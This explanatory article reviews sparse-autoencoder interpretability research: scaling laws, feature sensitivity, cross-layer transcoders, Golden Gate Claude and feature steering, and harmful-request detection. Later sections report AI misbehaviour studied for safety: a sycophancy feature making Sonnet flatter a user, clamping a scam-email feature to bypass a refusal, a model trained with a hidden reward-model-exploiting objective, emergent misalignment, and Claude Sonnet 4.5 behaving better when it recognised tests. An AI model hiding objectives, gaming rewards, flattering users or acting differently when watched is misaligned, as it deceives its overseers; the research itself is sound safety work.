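### How error falls with size

Gao and colleagues questioned Anthropic's way of finding scaling laws. A bigger dictionary can reach a lower error simply because it has more directions to choose from, and researchers want the features rather than the reconstruction. Stopping each run at the cheapest point for its error may leave the features half-trained. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the final error with n features in total and k active on each token:

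L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation vector would give an error of 1. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows. The second does not depend on n, so increasing n cannot bring the error below it.

| Features (k = 32) | First term | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
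| 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |

Using sixteen times as many features reduces the error from about 0.36 to 0.30. Halving the first term would take about 70 times as many features, and the error would not fall below 0.20 at this k however many were added. The team did not know why there is a floor. One possibility is that the activations contain noise, or some structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. The formula describes fully trained autoencoders, and OpenAI did not have enough compute to fully train the one with 16 million features.

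For GPT-4, the fitted number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of features. Training 16 times as many features therefore took about six times the data, rather than the 16 times implied by Anthropic's proportional rule. Data needs cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of features forever, because each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

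### How much of GPT-4 the autoencoder captures

Like the 2023 teams, OpenAI replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction to see how much the reconstruction leaves out. The score depends heavily on the baseline. The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% when the baseline is zeroed activations, as in Bricken and colleagues' test.

Gao and colleagues objected that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so much that even a poor autoencoder looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when its residual stream is zeroed. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference. But language models need much more compute for small improvements in loss, so a model trained with only a small fraction of the compute could also reach a loss of 2.18.

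The team instead asked how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This figure is more informative for explaining what a frontier model can do, because the abilities that distinguish it from a weaker model may be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The 79% and 94.5% from the one-layer model are not comparable with 98.2%, because zeroing one MLP layer leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. That does less damage to the model, so the same increase in loss from the autoencoder lowers the percentage much more.

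Neither figure shows whether the features are any good. A dictionary with unlimited features could give every activation vector its own entry and reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature, which would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore added other tests:

- They took 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single feature could do each one.
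- They built simple word patterns to predict when a feature fires and measured both false alarms and misses. Earlier automated scores could reward a description such as "stop" for a feature that fires only after "don't stop" or "can't stop".
- They removed features one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. In GPT-2, the effects were equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for the residual stream's own coordinates.

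Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Raising k improved results on the first and third but made features harder to describe with word patterns, so the best k depends on the test. The team also reported that many of the GPT-4 features were still not monosemantic enough when it looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones.

### Features that miss their own concept

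Both teams said that they lacked a ground truth to optimise. As a result, Templeton and colleagues found it much easier to check whether a feature's activations matched its description than to check its sensitivity, meaning whether it fired whenever it should. A feature that fires only on harmful requests is of limited use for detecting them if it misses half of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without relying on a written description. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested features from a million-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79% of the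 texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples, which suggests that the failures were mostly due to the features rather than to poorly generated texts.

Only about 6% of the interpretable features were this unreliable, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The test also excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, many because they fired too rarely to supply 15 examples. Features for rare concepts, which are the main reason to build a large dictionary, therefore remain untested.

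One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity constraint favors using only the algebra feature on algebra texts. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on those texts, which its strongest examples do not reveal. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent this by replacing a random 30% of the training tokens with an ellipsis, which breaks up words that usually occur together. With 20 active features per token, a score that is higher when there is less absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. The gains mostly faded when more features were active, and the dictionaries had only 4,096 features, so it is unclear whether the method would help in larger dictionaries,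 where sensitivity is lowest.

### Features spread across layers

Anthropic described cross-layer superposition as another, more fundamental limit. Nothing in particular about training keeps a feature within one layer, so several layers may each contribute part of it. The residual stream helps to some extent because it adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, but an autoencoder at the middle layer still cannot capture the parts that later layers add.

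In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the autoencoder with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation instead of a stored vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then represent something the model builds up over several layers.

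The team trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features across all of Haiku's layers. The largest Haiku version had a normalised error of 21.7%. In the research model, they replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder's predictions, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts that were easy for the model, but a 50% match still means that the replacement often behaves differently from the original.

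For a single prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of how active features contribute to later features and to the output. Templeton and colleagues had already found it useful to measure what features contribute to the output. When Sonnet had to say how John feels after he asks to be alone, the features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, while some of the most active features only recognised words such as "alone". The new graphs connect such features into chains, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. When a request for malware was disguised by scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were these extra nodes. The graphs also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine where in the text it gets information, so they cannot explain how it picks the right answer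 to some multiple-choice questions.

Combining layers can misrepresent how the model works. For an analogy that asks for the country of Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but it leaves out a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, so it is wrong if the model really works that way. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the real model and found reasonable agreement one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

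### Compute and open dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet. Cross-layer transcoders do not remove this obstacle, because they have to cover many layers at once.

Researchers outside the large companies mostly depend on what others release. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing these graphs on models with public weights. That December, Google DeepMind released dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes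 of data.

The *Gemma Scope 2* release (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer, but its widest dictionaries exist at only four depths in each model and have about a million features, the size of Anthropic's smallest for Sonnet. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models. The team reduced the computation they required by starting from features already trained on single layers and by skipping calculations for inactive features. There was less progress on the lack of a ground truth, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

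## Golden Gate Claude and the use of features to change or check a model

Researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, but they can still ask whether it helps with practical tasks. They have tried two main uses. Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing the strength of a feature, and detection uses a feature's strength to learn something about the text or the model. Anthropic reported striking examples of steering in May 2024. In later comparisons, features usually did worse than simpler methods.

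### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, or fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. They did the following at every token:

1. Run the model as far as the middle layer and take the activation vector x.
2. Encode x into feature strengths, decode these into the copy x̂, and record the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the strength of one feature, fⱼ, with a chosen value c.
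4. Decode the altered strengths and add e back.
5. Pass the result to the next layer and let the model continue.

Without e, the model's behaviour would change even if every feature kept its original strength. With it, everything cancels except the change to one feature, so the new activation vector is

x′ = x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

where dⱼ is the feature's direction. The team expressed c as a multiple of the highest strength it had observed for that feature. If the highest strength were 8, for example, clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum would set c to 80. The model would then receive a push of 80 along dⱼ on tokens where the feature was inactive, and 74 on a token where its strength was already 6. At high settings, clamping therefore has almost the same effect on every token, whatever the text is about.

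Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature's activation outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features normally activate together, and they were changing only one. They mostly set the feature to between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and could repeat one token indefinitely.

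When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. A less famous example shows more about what a feature does. The team gave Sonnet a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the addition feature to five times its maximum. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. The feature had changed one step of the reasoning, and the rest of the answer was still coherent.

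### The 24-hour demonstration

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with a strengthened Golden Gate Bridge feature. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and its response to a request for a love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Anthropic created Golden Gate Claude by making what it called a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It did this without adding an instruction to the prompt, which could produce similar answers, or fine-tuning the model on extra examples, which would have changed its weights.

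The demonstration was good evidence that the feature affects what Sonnet writes. Researchers had identified the feature from text and pictures that activate it, yet it also changed answers in conversations unrelated to bridges. Because users chose their own questions, the effect could not depend on a few well-chosen prompts. But Anthropic had picked an unusually clear feature, and the demonstration did not measure what else had changed. Although the edit altered only one direction, its effects may have been broader.

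### Features related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to possible harms. They found features for security flaws in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, among others, and clamped several of them.

One feature responds to sycophantic praise, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally pointed out that it was an old idiom. With the feature set to five times its maximum, Sonnet called the user an "unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history.

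In another example, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this on request, but by default Sonnet claimed that it had. The team noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before this answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

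An advantage of dictionary learning is that researchers do not have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. The team had not expected the internal-conflict feature to matter, for example. However, this was a single case, and they already knew that Sonnet's answer was false. A useful lie detector would have to separate true answers from false ones across many conversations.

Steering can also weaken safeguards. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. Setting a scam-email feature to 10 times its maximum activation made it write one requesting $1,000,000.

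Templeton and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many might plausibly be. They also warned against treating such features as evidence that a model is dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper was more critical. Earlier that month, he had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. In *EIS XIII* (2024), written on the day the paper appeared, he praised its experiments but said the paper fell short of his expectations. He had begun to worry that "safety washing", or making research look more relevant to safety than it is, explained Anthropic's recent interpretability work better than practical safety goals did.

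Outsiders can test whether features are more useful than the alternatives. Templeton and colleagues made only a small comparison of this kind. In seven cases where a feature had steered Sonnet successfully, they built an alternative direction by taking the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. They used only one or two texts of each kind, and most of these directions failed. How such directions would perform with more examples remained an open question.

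### Steering put to the test

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations instead of clamping the feature, and tried nine strengths between −20 and 20. The model's accuracy on general-knowledge and medical questions held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. If the two studies used the same scale, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was well outside the range where accuracy held up.

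Even within that range, features had effects their labels did not suggest. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. More encouragingly, a feature for balance and multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the same test.

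Anthropic pointed out that the text that activates a feature need not match the feature's effect on the output. In a preliminary comparison, prompts steered answers on abortion and immigration about as selectively as features did.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of features in Google DeepMind's dictionaries. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. For detection, they measured AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC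 of 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

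Templeton and colleagues had also compared SAE features with this kind of direction, the difference between average activations, but used only a handful of labelled examples per concept. With 144 examples per concept, the direction beat SAE features at both tasks.

The last three rows help to explain the poor result for features. Using the labelled examples to choose a feature greatly improved detection, so many of the original descriptions were probably inaccurate or too narrow. But it did not improve steering, which again suggests that the best feature for recognising a concept may not be the best one for producing it. Even with this improvement, detection scored barely higher than a classifier that only counted words.

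In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had underestimated SAEs by using poorly chosen features. They looked for features that fired on Stack Exchange posts with a particular user-assigned tag and on few others. They discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the best matches and tuned the clamping strength for each one. These features steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting did. The comparison is somewhat generous to SAEs because the selection process favours concepts that the dictionary captures well. Jørgensen and Hansen also noted that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

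Prompting is less useful when the user is trying to get around the model's instructions. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested steering as a defence against such attempts in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They took the features active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and tested which ones increased refusals on 250 other prompts. They clamped the best one to a strength of 10 or 12, this time in absolute units.

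| Setting | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) | Success of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58% | 6% | 69% | 56% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 29% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 43% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 33% |

The feature made the model much more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but at the higher setting the model also refused two thirds of the safe ones. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 36%. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so the feature must have interfered with its abilities in some other way. Against attacks spread over several messages, a simple safety instruction worked better on average than the feature and barely reduced performance on general knowledge. In a poster on the same work, O'Brien and colleagues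 reported a similar tradeoff in Llama 3.1 8B and suggested steering only when a prompt appears harmful.

An open attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude also used Llama 3.1 8B, with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. The best steering strength was only about twice the feature's observed maximum, and much higher strengths produced strings such as "E E E E". On AxBench's scale, steering at the best strength scored 0.44, while instructing the model to mention the tower scored 1.67. Clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed amount, but changing eight Eiffel Tower features at once added little. It is unclear why Sonnet stayed coherent at 5 or 10 times a feature's maximum.

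### Detecting harmful requests

Detection does not disturb the model, so it avoids the main drawback of steering. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features could identify prompts from users with harmful intentions. They compared the features with linear probes, which learn a single direction from labelled examples. The team expected a classifier that used only a few interpretable features to avoid relying on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

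The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, including some that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind. On unfamiliar prompts, however, it did noticeably worse than the probe. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

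Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations left out information. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Features did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such accidental patterns. In that paper's tests, logistic regression on the activations outperformed classifiers built from SAE features on average.

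Smith and colleagues said that their probing result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also reported disappointing results, and the few clear successes mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools. It turned to other work, including comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

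Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed that the experiment was a fair test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe at this task, because a classifier does not necessarily generalise better by relying on fewer concepts. He thought a better test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap is still evidence against SAEs. Marks's objection weakens the result as evidence about what the dictionary contains, but it gives no reason to monitor for harmful requests with SAE features rather than a probe that is more accurate and needs less compute.

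Marks saw more promise in cases where researchers lack the data to train a suitable probe. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, there are no examples that would correct this. A person can instead inspect the features the classifier uses and remove those related to gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, although deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too.

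### Auditing models

Auditors may not know what kind of problem they are looking for, in which case they cannot train a probe to detect it. In 2025, Anthropic tested several auditing methods on a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's responses during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three discovered it, using methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs. The audit therefore showed that features can help investigators, but it did not show that they are necessary.

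OpenAI used features that year to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers compared feature activations in GPT-4o before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features. One, for a toxic persona, influenced the misbehaviour most and helped predict which models would show it. The features were useful for diagnosis, but ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

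Anthropic made a similar comparison in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Over training, features for fake or suspicious content became more active when the model faced tests of its behaviour. Suppressing the model's internal signs that it was being tested made it misbehave more often in some cases, which suggested that its good results depended partly on recognising the tests.

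Google DeepMind released its Gemma 3 dictionaries even after lowering the priority of SAE research. Smith and colleagues had recommended linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor unsafe behaviour. They thought SAEs were most promising for exploring failures that nobody yet understood.
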